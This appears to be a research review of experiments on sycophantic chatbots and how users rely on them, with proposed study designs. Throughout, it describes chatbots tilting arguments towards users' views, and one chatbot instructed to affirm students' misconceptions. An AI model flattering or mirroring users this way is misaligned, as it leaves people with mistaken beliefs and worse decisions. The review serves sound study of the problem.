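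Higher trust need not lead to more over-reliance, and among the dermatologists trust and reliance were only weakly linked. Naveed and Fain's participants trusted the objective assistant half a point less than the default, yet changed their opinions about as often with it (36% of discussions) as with the default (38%). Those changes are hard to interpret because there was no correct opinion about the four-day week. Researchers can get closer to an answer by measuring task performance or choices with money at stake. For Daniel, a direct test would be to ask the chatbot about another repair, one on which he had no opinion for it to mirror, and see whether he followed its advice when it was wrong.

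## Do users discount advice from an assistant that tends to agree?

People may discount some of an ordinary chatbot's agreement, but the evidence is weaker than it first appears. Two experiments measured what people did after talking with an agreeable chatbot, not how much they trusted it. In the larger one, a chatbot that mostly supported people's first inclinations still moved their choices away from them. In the smaller one, students spent nearly half their time acting on bad advice that matched their own mistakes. Both results can be true, partly because each experiment compared the agreeable chatbot with something different.

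### Opposite leanings moved closer together

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked 1,510 Americans to make ten decisions each from a set of 30. The decisions included sharing money with a stranger, dividing $1,000 between savings and a stock fund, and estimating a tax bill. Most had real money at stake.

Before deciding, participants said which way they were leaning, for instance towards sending the stranger a substantial amount or towards sending little or nothing. For each task, the researchers then randomly assigned them to decide without a chatbot, to talk with an ordinary one for about three minutes, or to talk with a more sycophantic one. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, but the more sycophantic one was also instructed to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons. A ready-made opening message, which participants could edit,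 told the chatbot which way they leaned.

To measure how far the chatbots took the user's side, the researchers listed 201 arguments that might come up and had another language model record which ones each chatbot raised. Their regression implies that the ordinary chatbot raised a typical argument about 40% of the time when the argument supported the user's leaning and 26% of the time when it didn't, a gap of about 14 percentage points. They report a gap of 29 points, but that figure is the sum of two such gaps, one for the arguments on each side of the decision. The same correction reduces the more sycophantic chatbot's gap from 59 points to about 29.

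The ordinary chatbot was still slanted, with 62% of its arguments on the user's side, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic one. When the researchers sent the same opening messages to 102 other models, every model favoured the user's side on average, although about three-quarters did so less strongly than the ordinary chatbot did.

Without a chatbot, the average choices of people leaning in opposite directions were 1.03 standard deviations apart. The ordinary chatbot narrowed this gap by 0.22, or about a fifth, and both groups moved by similar amounts. The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, though often by too little to rule out chance. The more sycophantic chatbot narrowed it by only 0.03, which could easily be chance. The extra agreement therefore kept people closer to their first leanings, but it didn't drive the two groups further apart than having no chatbot did. If people had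 reacted against the extra agreement, the more sycophantic chatbot should have narrowed the gap more than the ordinary one.

Three yes-or-no tasks account for some of the narrowing between the groups. Someone who was already going to say yes can only switch to no, so any change of mind brings the groups closer together. When the researchers replaced these choices with ratings of how certain people were, the narrowing fell to about 0.13.

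Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers, mainly in economics, psychology and computer science, and asked how a sycophantic chatbot would affect the gap. About 82% expected it to widen, and only 10% expected it to narrow by as much as it did. The respondents had just read an explanation of sycophancy, which may have made widening seem more likely.

Participants also rated how certain they were that the right decision lay above or below a set amount. The more sycophantic chatbot pushed the two groups' ratings apart by 0.12 standard deviations. People became surer that their own side was right but chose much the same as they would have without a chatbot, so recording only their choices would not have revealed this effect.

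### Subtracting the slant

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that slanted advice can bring people's views closer together because users expect a chatbot to take their side, and they correct for this much as the Bayesian user did in the earlier calculations. In their model, the chatbot forms an honest estimate, then shifts it towards the user's leaning. The user subtracts the shift they expect and takes a weighted average of the result and their own view.

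Suppose Priya would put £700 of her £1,000 into shares and Tom would put in £300, a gap of £400. A chatbot's honest recommendation to both would be £500, but it shifts its advice by £100 towards each user, telling Priya £600 and Tom £400. If they both expect this shift, they both work out that the honest figure is £500. If they then move halfway towards it, Priya invests £600 and Tom £400, so the gap falls to £200. The general formula is:

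change in gap = w × [2 × (actual shift − expected shift) − original gap]

Here *w* is the weight people give to the advice, which is 0.5 in the example. If people correctly anticipate the shift, the middle term disappears and sycophancy does no damage. In practice the shift varies, and under the model, people who are less sure of its size should give the advice less weight. Unpredictable sycophancy therefore makes people lose some of the benefit of good advice, even if they adjust for the sycophancy as well as possible.

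The next table adds a chatbot with a larger shift, and users who expect no shift at all.

| Chatbot's shift | Final gap if users expect a £100 shift | Final gap if users expect no shift |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | £400 | £400 |
| £100 | £200 | £300 |
| £200 | £300 | £400 |

In the right-hand column, users who take everything at face value also move closer together when the shift is £100, because the advice is still less extreme than their own views. When the shift is £200, the gap between them doesn't change. In the experiment, too, the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap somewhat and the more sycophantic one hardly narrowed it. The main results therefore fit both people who discount the chatbot's agreement and people who don't.

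The model also assumes a kind of sycophancy that users can undo. If Priya knows that the chatbot added £100 to its honest estimate, she can subtract £100 to recover it. If the chatbot had repeated her figure, as the echoing hotel adviser sometimes did, its answer would contain no honest estimate to recover.

### Better answers and frequent users

On the seven tasks that had a correct answer, such as the size of the tax bill, talking with the ordinary chatbot reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations compared with having no chatbot. Users who leaned in opposite directions also moved closer together when the chatbot stated more facts or mentioned a number near the right answer. Longer conversations didn't bring them closer, so extra time to think is an unlikely explanation. These findings are good evidence that the chatbot gave people useful information, but people could have used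 it without correcting for any slant.

The best evidence for discounting comes from frequent users, who have had more chance to learn how chatbots behave. The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.26 standard deviations among people who used AI at least weekly and by 0.10 among the rest. Conlon and Schwardmann's model predicts this if less experienced users underestimate the chatbot's slant. But frequent users also found the conversations more useful, so the gap may have narrowed more for them because they gave the advice more weight.

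Results for the more sycophantic chatbot give a rough way to choose between these explanations. In the table, expecting a £100 shift reduces the final gap by £100 whether the actual shift is £100 or £200, so people who have learned to discount should have an advantage with both chatbots. In the experiment, frequent users had no visible advantage with the more sycophantic one, which narrowed the gap by about 0.03 in both groups. This fits better with frequent users giving advice more weight, because giving more weight to advice that leaves the gap unchanged on average makes no difference to the average gap. The estimates are too imprecise to settle the matter.

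### Novices with the wrong idea

Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, studied 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning. Each student tried to improve two faulty programs, using a sycophantic chatbot for one and a corrective chatbot for the other, with 10 to 15 minutes for each. One program predicted who had a high income, and the other predicted which wines were good. The researchers had planted four conceptual errors in each program. For example, one group of people greatly outnumbered the other in the income data, and the code didn't account for this.

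Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1 and received a list of the student's likely misconceptions from another model, which had seen the solutions. With this list, the corrective chatbot pointed out mistakes without further instruction. The team instructed the sycophantic chatbot to affirm the student's beliefs even when they were flawed, and never to correct them or hint at a better answer. Students were asked to write down their own theories first and start from those, because a student who only asks what is wrong with the code gives the chatbot nothing to agree with.

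Two researchers then labelled the questions, replies and code changes in each session. They grouped these into stretches of work with a single goal, such as trying out one fix, and sorted the stretches into five categories:

- over-reliance, where the student made a conceptually wrong change on the chatbot's recommendation
- under-reliance, where the student ignored good advice
- appropriate reliance on the chatbot, where the student followed good advice
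- appropriate reliance on oneself, where the student ignored bad advice
- conceptual discussion, where the student asked for an explanation and changed nothing

Students over-relied on the sycophantic chatbot for 47.4% of their time with it, and on the corrective one for 3%. These figures are labeled as shares of interactions in the paper's summary diagram, but the team calculated them as shares of time. They scaled every session to the same length, found the fraction spent in each category, and combined the 24 sessions with each chatbot. So 47.4% is not the percentage of students who over-relied or of wrong suggestions they accepted.

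The students relied on the sycophantic and corrective chatbots, rightly or wrongly, in similar shares of their work, so they weren't more willing to follow the sycophantic one. A similar share of their questions to each chatbot contained misconceptions. The quality of the advice differed, as it did for the hotel reviewer once the adviser began echoing. One of the paper's two definitions of over-reliance requires the chatbot to have confirmed a mistaken idea, which the corrective chatbot was much less likely to do. The figures therefore show how much damage the sycophantic advice did, but reveal little about the students' judgment.

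Bo and colleagues scored the finished programs on new data, using a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. On average, students achieved 49.3% of the improvement possible from fixing all the planted errors when they used the corrective chatbot, but 4.8% when they used the sycophantic one. The result with the sycophantic chatbot was not reliably better than leaving the program alone.

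Quizzes before and after each session showed that students' mistaken beliefs moved towards the truth with the corrective chatbot but not, on average, with the sycophantic one. The team says sycophancy reinforced misconceptions, but the quiz results are stronger evidence that it left them in place. Students who often used chatbots seemed less affected on this quiz. This matches the larger experiment's result for the ordinary chatbot, but 24 students are too few to support a firm conclusion.

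### Who noticed?

Bo and colleagues report that 71% of the students (17 of 24) didn't notice the sycophancy, meaning they mentioned nothing related to agreement when an interviewer asked how the two chatbots had differed. Twelve had noticed no difference, and the other five mentioned something else, such as formatting or depth of explanation. Students also rated the two chatbots about equally for helpfulness and reliability, although they thought the corrective one had offered more alternative ideas. One student blamed their own irrelevant questions for a poor result with the sycophantic chatbot.

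Students who knew that chatbots tend to agree didn't always spot it. When the interviewer raised the subject, 12 students described chatbots outside the experiment that gave inconsistent answers to keep agreeing. Only four of those 12 had named anything related to agreement as a difference between the two chatbots they had just used.

This helps explain why the two experiments had such different results. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot behaved much like the ones people already knew, so users had some chance of learning what to expect from it. The sycophantic chatbot the students used agreed far more than usual, and nobody had warned them.

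The students also had less information to weigh against their own views. In the larger experiment, 38% of the ordinary chatbot's arguments went against the user's leaning, while the students' sycophantic chatbot was instructed to offer no alternatives. Even a student who completely discounted its agreement would not have learned that the data were unbalanced.

### Better than nothing, worse than honest

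The experiments also made different comparisons. Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether a moderately sycophantic chatbot is better than none, while Bo and colleagues tested whether an extremely sycophantic one is worse than one that corrects mistakes. Both can be true, just as the hotel reviewer did better with the echoing adviser than alone but worse than with the honest one.

Neither experiment included the other's comparison. No students debugged a program without a chatbot, so we don't know whether the sycophantic one made their programs worse than they would have been. If students working alone would have achieved 20% of the possible improvement, the sycophantic chatbot lowered their results by about 15 points and the corrective one raised them by about 29. If they would have achieved none, the sycophantic chatbot did their programs no harm, and the whole difference came from the corrective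 one's good tutoring.

The larger experiment had no neutral chatbot, but its results allow a rough estimate of how one would have performed. When the share of arguments on the user's side rose from 62% to 77%, the chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.18 standard deviations less. If the effect is linear, a chatbot that split its arguments equally would have narrowed the gap by about 0.36 standard deviations instead of 0.22. So ordinary sycophancy may have kept users from getting the full benefit of the advice, even though they were better off with the chatbot than without it.

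Studies of trust need the same care because they make different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared a supportive assistant with a critical one, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* mainly compares an agreeable assistant with a neutral one, and Naveed and Fain used a chatbot's default behaviour as their baseline.

The right comparison depends on the question. Someone deciding whether to consult a chatbot needs to know how they would do without it, while a company deciding how agreeable to make one needs to compare it with a less agreeable version. Detecting induced reliance also requires an assistant that mirrors users less, because a group without AI can't show whether people would have relied less on a more independent assistant.

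### Right on average

Conlon and Schwardmann conclude only that users adjust for sycophancy *on average*, so individual users may still correct by the wrong amount. Suppose a chatbot shifts its advice by £100 towards every user's opinion. Half the users make no correction, and the other half, who are more cynical, correct by £200. The average correction is exactly £100, and the gap between people like Priya and people like Tom shrinks just as it would if everyone had corrected perfectly. Yet half the users follow the chatbot too far towards their own opinion, and the other half discard good advice.

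The experiment can't show how many of its participants were like either group. Each person had only three or four conversations with each chatbot, always about different decisions, and nobody can observe what the same person would have chosen in the same task without a chatbot. The results for objective tasks are also averages, so errors can fall overall while people who start with a particular misconception, like the students, keep it.

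People can also discount a chatbot's disagreement when they should discount its agreement. One of the students told the corrective chatbot that the income program couldn't be overfitting, which means learning quirks of the training data that don't hold elsewhere. The chatbot correctly replied that it was. The student dismissed the correction, left the error in place, and later gave the chatbot a low reliability rating because it had disagreed.

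## Which study designs can tell the two kinds of reliance apart?

No single experiment seems to have separated considered from induced reliance yet, but six study designs could each show part of the difference. Induced reliance should shrink when an assistant stops mirroring its users. Considered reliance should track the quality of the advice and persist after users learn how the assistant produced it. People often can't say which kind of reliance theirs is, so researchers have to change what information the assistant has, whether its advice is right, or what users know about it, and see which users behave differently.

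### Hide the user's view from the assistant

The most direct approach is to ask everyone for their opinion and randomise whether the chatbot sees it. Suppose 200 people with broken boilers have booked an engineer but lean towards buying a new boiler. Each person describes the fault in one box and gives their opinion in another. The software sends the chatbot both boxes for half of them, and only the description for the other half. If 60 of the 100 people whose opinions were sent cancel the engineer, compared with 45 of the other 100, then showing the chatbot their opinions made cancelling about 15 percentage points more common. Having to state an opinion can't explain the gap, since everyone did so.

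Most experiments on agreeable assistants have changed the assistant's instructions rather than hiding the user's view from it. Conlon and Schwardmann, for example, let both of their chatbots see which way the user leaned. Instructions to be agreeable can also change an assistant's tone or how much information it gives, so it is harder to tell what caused an effect. Hiding the user's view avoids this problem, but no experiment with human participants appears to have done it in quite this form.

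The comparison would underestimate mirroring if the description revealed the opinion, such as by calling the boiler "ancient". It could also overestimate mirroring, because an opinion can be useful evidence. Someone who has watched their boiler fail for three winters has information the chatbot lacks, and a good adviser would take that into account.

*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) addresses this second problem in tests of language models. The models estimated probabilities, such as the chance that a negotiation would end in a deal. The prompt contained either no opinion, a third person's opinion, or the same opinion stated as the user's own. A model whose estimate shifts equally far for either person's opinion may be treating any opinion as evidence. A larger shift when the opinion is the user's is harder to justify.

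If we convert the average results to a model that starts at 50%, the user's opinion moved GPT-4o mini to about 60% and Llama 3.2 3B to about 63%. Comparing only the results with and without the user's opinion would make the two models look similarly sycophantic. But a third person's opinion also moved GPT-4o mini to 58%, while it moved Llama slightly below 50%. Atwell and colleagues note that mentioning a third person's opinion may hint at what the user thinks, so their comparison could miss some sycophancy. The boiler experiment could add a similar comparison by telling the chatbot, for a third group of owners, that a neighbour favours a new boiler.

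The closest large trial with people, *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), varied the personal information an assistant could see. In the trial, 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had sought personal advice said they had followed it, compared with 59.5% of the control group. More than 60% reported following even the highest-stakes advice.

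Luettgau and colleagues randomised whether GPT-4o could see the demographic details and questionnaire answers of the people seeking personal advice. Access to this information raised the reported rate of following advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. Mirroring could have contributed, but advice that fits someone's circumstances is also easier to follow, which the researchers consider a likely explanation. Participants reported their own behaviour, and some may have already planned to do what the model advised. Existing plans can't fully explain why people followed the advice, though, because they were more likely to follow advice that had surprised them.

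The team also used an AI grader to rate how sycophantic GPT-4o had been in each conversation. They found no link between overall sycophancy and following the advice, although they did find one for flattery and validation-seeking in an exploratory analysis. As they point out, people who invite flattery may also be readier to follow advice. Testing for a causal effect would still require an experiment that randomises the mirroring.

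### Cross right and wrong advice with matched and opposed advice

Hiding the user's view from the AI shows how much mirroring matters, but not whether people can tell good advice from bad. To test that, researchers need both right and wrong advice, some of which matches a person's first answer and some of which opposes it. They also need a control group that answers twice without any advice.

Here are some invented results for questions with two possible answers. Each percentage is the share of people whose final answer was the one the assistant advised.

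| | Advice right | Advice wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice opposes the first answer | 60% | 30% | 30 points |
| Advice matches the first answer | 95% | 90% | 5 points |

Discrimination is the difference between how often people accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice. When advice contradicts what people already think, they accept it twice as often if it is right. When it matches what they think, they end up agreeing with it almost regardless of whether it is right. If half of all advice matches, discrimination averages 17.5 points. If an agreeable assistant raises that share to 80%, the average falls to 10 points, even though people treat each kind of advice exactly as before.

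Wrong matched advice accounts for only five points of the 90%, because 85% of people in the control group kept their first answer without any advice. The other 15% switched to the other option on their own, so half of the 30% who accepted wrong opposed advice might have switched without it.

But a single control figure isn't enough. With only two options, advice matches a person's first answer only when both are right or both are wrong. So even if the experimenter randomises whether the advice is right, whether it matches still depends on the person's first answer. People whose first answer is right may know more, and so may be less likely to change it. Suppose the 85% is the average of 90% among people whose first answer was right and 80% among an equal number whose first answer was wrong.

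| First answer | Advice | End at the advised option | Would do so without advice | Effect of advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right (matched) | 95% | 90% | +5 points |
| Wrong | Wrong (matched) | 90% | 80% | +10 points |
| Wrong | Right (opposed) | 60% | 20% | +40 points |
| Right | Wrong (opposed) | 30% | 10% | +20 points |

The assistant's agreement does more to keep people from changing wrong answers than right ones. On their own, 20% of the people who started out wrong would have corrected themselves, but the assistant's agreement cut that to 10%. The usual measures of reliance would leave these people out.

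Researchers have run parts of this design. Hedman and colleagues' study of eardrum photographs had all four combinations but no control group. A press release from the University of Bayreuth (2026) shows how a control group can help measure the effect of misleading advice. In one group of financially capable people, more than 87% chose correctly without advice, and fewer than half did after a misleading AI recommendation. Misleading advice therefore lowered this group's rate of correct choices by more than 37 percentage points.

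Even the full version would mainly test how people respond to agreement, because a scripted adviser doesn't mirror anyone. Researchers could tell a random half of the participants that the adviser had seen their first answer and might echo it. People who understand this warning should give matched advice less weight and treat opposed advice much as before. The design also needs a first answer, which learners like Zheng and colleagues' students may not have.

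### Agreement with a decision, or with its reasons

An adviser can match someone's decision without matching their reasons. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*. They had 121 people in the US and UK complete a questionnaire about their values, then read eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three AI advisers. The researchers used the questionnaire to work out which option each person's values favoured.

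One dilemma was whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay home to prepare a work presentation. A participant who valued caring for others above achievement would have seen replies along these lines:

| What the adviser shared | Recommendation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Decision and reasons | Go to the party | Being there shows that you care about your friend |
| Decision only | Go to the party | It shows competence and strengthens your reputation |
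| Reasons only | Stay home | Caring for a friend also means not overextending yourself |

When asked which adviser they would want to consult on a similar decision, participants chose the one that shared only their reasons 40% of the time, the one that shared both their reasons and their decision 31%, and the one that shared only their decision 29%. The first adviser's lead over each of the others was statistically significant.

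The apparent conflict with evidence that people prefer agreeable assistants may not be real, because Park and colleagues didn't ask participants what they themselves would do. Someone who generally values friendship over achievement may still want to stay home before an important presentation. The adviser meant to oppose that person's decision would then have agreed with it. The researchers acknowledge that a person's values needn't predict their choice. They also left out a fourth kind of adviser, one that shared neither the participant's decision nor their reasons. Without it, we can't tell whether people would welcome any contrary recommendation or only one that appeals to their own values.

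Next, participants imagined using the same advisers for new tasks, without seeing what the advisers would say. Compared with the earlier choices, preferences shifted by 12.9 percentage points from the adviser that shared only their reasons towards the one that shared both. This erased the earlier lead, but participants didn't reliably prefer any of the three. They rejected all three more often as the advisers' role expanded, from 12% of choices about whom to consult to 27% of choices about drafting a message for them to review and 38% of choices about acting on their behalf. People with stronger values were more likely to refuse help with consulting and drafting.

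Choosing an adviser is different from relying on one. Someone may enjoy hearing from a devil's advocate and then ignore everything it says, or depend heavily on an adviser they wouldn't have picked. The choices in Park and colleagues' study were also hypothetical, and the researchers didn't measure whether any reply changed a participant's decision.

Their distinction is still useful for designing experiments on reliance. An assistant can argue against a user's decision by appealing to the user's own values. This advice mirrors part of what the user thinks, but a researcher who classified advice only by its conclusion would record it as independent.

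### Give everyone the same advice afterwards

Agreement may also affect how people treat later advice that doesn't echo their views. To test this, researchers could give people either an agreeable or a neutral assistant for a while, then show everyone the same advice on a new subject, with some planted errors. If the agreeable assistant's users accepted more of the errors, their earlier experience must have caused this, because the advice was identical.

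In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) ran a similar study, but varied personalisation instead of agreement. Over five days, 992 people discussed relationships with an AI assistant. One version remembered their earlier conversations, another had a summary of their questionnaire answers, and the third had no personal information. Everyone then listed alternative uses for a paperclip and could consult 20 ready-made AI suggestions. Ten were plausible, such as resetting a router, and ten were meant to be impossible, such as slicing loaves of bread.

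People whose assistant remembered them accepted, on average, 0.12 more of the impossible suggestions than people whose assistant had no personal information. Those whose assistant had the questionnaire accepted 0.17 more. Both differences could easily be due to chance, and the margins of error make an increase of much more than half a suggestion unlikely.

But the task may have been too forgiving to detect over-reliance. Akbulut and colleagues promised participants 10 cents for each valid use, up to 20 uses, plus $2 if all 20 were plausible. Someone who copied the ten plausible suggestions and couldn't think of ten more had already lost the $2, so they risked nothing by adding doubtful ones. One of the "impossible" uses, replacing a compass needle, is possible with a magnetised steel paperclip. A better version would deduct money for each wrong answer and make the bad suggestions clearly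 impossible.

The study also shows how hard it is to change only one feature of an assistant. After the first session, people with either personalised version reported being less receptive to its advice. The version with a memory had nothing to remember yet, but it already had different instructions, which may explain the result. An experiment on agreement would face a similar problem if the agreeable assistant gave worse answers during the first stage, because people who noticed would have good reason to trust it less. The agreeable version and the one it is compared with should therefore be equally accurate on whatever users can check.

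The three-week study in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* had a suitable first stage, but it measured where people wanted to seek advice, not whether they followed bad advice. Their preferences changed early and the change lasted all three weeks, so a test with planted errors might have detected any effect early too.

### Show people what the other side heard

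Researchers could also show participants what the assistant told someone with the opposite view. If Daniel learned that the chatbot had called a plan to repair the same boiler equally sound, he would have reason to rebook the engineer. Ruth would have reason to become more confident if she learned that it had recommended a new boiler even to someone hoping for a repair.

Counting everyone who changes their mind would overstate the effect of mirroring, because the other user's reply also contains arguments. Daniel might reconsider only because he read four good reasons to repair a boiler. Some participants should therefore read the same arguments without learning where they came from.

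In a hypothetical study, 10% of people change their decision when they see nothing new, 30% when they read the opposing arguments, and 45% when they also learn that the same chatbot gave those arguments to someone with the opposite view. The arguments account for 20 points of the change, and learning that the chatbot tailored its arguments accounts for another 15.

Some of those 15 points could come from general alarm. To find out, researchers could make the same disclosure to people whom the assistant had contradicted. People who discount advice sensibly should keep following it in this case, because an assistant that contradicted them wasn't echoing them. If participants abandon the advice here too, the disclosure has probably just made them nervous.

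This design appears to be only a proposal so far, but it would be easy to add to existing experiments. Many researchers already explain at the end how their assistant worked. Akbulut and colleagues, for instance, told participants which version they had used only after collecting their answers. Asking participants to reconsider one decision after the explanation would be enough for a first test.

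### Record what people check

The switch rate and the weight of advice assume that a person accepts or rejects a recommendation at a particular moment. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that long conversations with chatbots often have no such moment, and that people may accept one part of a reply while rejecting another. Among other measures, they propose recording whether users click on sources or ask follow-up questions. They suggest that users who rely heavily on a chatbot but rarely check its replies may be over-relying on it, even when the usual measures show no problem.

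Aviation researchers have long recorded whether people check advice, which doesn't require a first answer or a planted error. This measure could also detect the effect of agreement on someone like Daniel, whose opinion never changed. Researchers would randomise whether the assistant mirrored people and compare how often each group sought other evidence. They would have to record checks made outside the chat too, since Daniel's most important check was an engineer's visit.

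A low count of checks isn't necessarily a bad sign. Ruth had already done her checking, and other people may reasonably skip a check that is more trouble than a mistake would be. Some aviation researchers calculated an optimal amount of checking for this reason. A high count can also mislead, because asking an agreeable chatbot "So a new boiler really is best?" counts as a follow-up question but mostly invites another yes. Studies should give more weight to checks that draw on something other than the assistant.

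For writing tasks, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the assistant's text the user adopts. This measure has the same weakness as the agreement rate. If an assistant compliments a draft and returns it almost unchanged, the final text will closely resemble the assistant's version, even though the assistant contributed almost nothing. They also propose comparing the user's own draft with the final text, which avoids this problem by showing that little changed. But this comparison would miss a user who stopped revising because of the compliment.

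They also propose judging reliance by its results, days or weeks later if necessary. Over-reliance would then mean relying on the assistant and failing to get the desired outcome. That makes sense where there is no agreed standard for answers, but it can't distinguish Ruth from Daniel. If both boilers were beyond repair, Ruth and Daniel would both count as having relied appropriately.

People's own reports of the outcome are even less informative. In the UK trial, people who followed advice about a personal problem rated its benefit about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who didn't. The gap was about as large for suggestions about hobbies. Feeling better after following advice is therefore weak evidence that the advice was good.

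The *calibration curve* they suggest is more promising. It plots how often people rely on an assistant's answers against how often those answers are right, using planted errors where necessary. The line rises if people rely more on better answers and stays flat if they don't. Researchers could draw separate curves for matched and opposed advice. In the invented example, the line for opposed advice would be much steeper.

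### Compare changes in confidence with Bayes' rule

Another way to detect the effect of matched advice is to ask people how confident they are before and after receiving it. Naveed and Fain tested four versions of a chatbot, which changed people's opinions about equally often, but people who talked to the objective version were more likely to lose confidence than those who talked to the default. We can't tell whether they lost too much confidence or too little without a standard for how confident they should have been.

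Bayes' rule can provide a benchmark. Atwell and colleagues asked language models how likely an outcome was, then how likely a piece of evidence would be if the outcome happened and if it didn't. From these answers they calculated how likely the outcome should be given the evidence, and compared this with the model's own estimate. They then added the user's opinion to see whether it moved the model's estimate closer to the calculated figure or further away. The method doesn't require knowing the correct answers, because it tests only whether a model's estimates are consistent with each other.

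People could answer similar questions about an assistant. Suppose a woman is 60% sure of her answer. She thinks the chatbot would agree with her 80% of the time if she were right and 20% of the time if she were wrong. It agrees, and she becomes 90% sure. On her own assumptions, she should be 86% sure. But if the chatbot echoes her answer half the time and behaves as she assumes the other half, she should be only 69% sure, as in the earlier calculation. In that case, about 4 of her 21 points of excess confidence come from faulty reasoning and 17 from misjudging the chatbot, so better information about the chatbot would help her much more than a lesson in probability.

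A person can also reach the right number by accident. Some of the models underreacted to evidence, and the user's opinion then moved them closer to the calculated probability, which Atwell and colleagues describe as being right for the wrong reason. This finding partly follows from their selection of cases in which a model's estimate was too low and then rose. But an overcautious person could reach the correct 69% in a similar way, by underrating the evidence and then raising their estimate because of a compliment. To rule this out, researchers would have to vary how often the chatbot echoes people and see whether people's confidence changes with it.

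Researchers don't seem to have tried this full set of questions on users of a mirroring chatbot. Asking participants how often the chatbot would agree with them if they were wrong may make them suspicious of its agreement, so researchers could put that question to a separate group or save it until the end.

### What an average says about one person

Even if researchers ran them perfectly, all six designs would estimate only how groups of people behave. In the boiler experiment, 60 of 100 people cancelled the engineer when the chatbot was given their opinion, compared with 45 of 100 when it wasn't. The difference estimates mirroring's net effect on the group, so it doesn't establish that mirroring caused exactly 15 of the 60 cancellations, or a quarter.

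That is correct only if mirroring never stopped anyone from cancelling. Some people distrust an assistant that seems to agree with everything they say, and might have cancelled only after a more independent reply. At the extreme, out of every 100 people, mirroring could have caused 55 to cancel and stopped 40 others who would otherwise have cancelled, with the remaining 5 cancelling either way. The totals would still be 60 with mirroring and 45 without, so mirroring could have caused anywhere from 25% to 92% of the 60 cancellations.

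Testing the same person repeatedly would help somewhat. A researcher could give Daniel 50 household questions, hide his opinion from the chatbot on a random half, and find that he usually checks less when the chatbot is given his opinion. But this wouldn't show whether a reply that didn't mirror his opinion would have changed his decision about the boiler, because he might have cancelled the engineer anyway.
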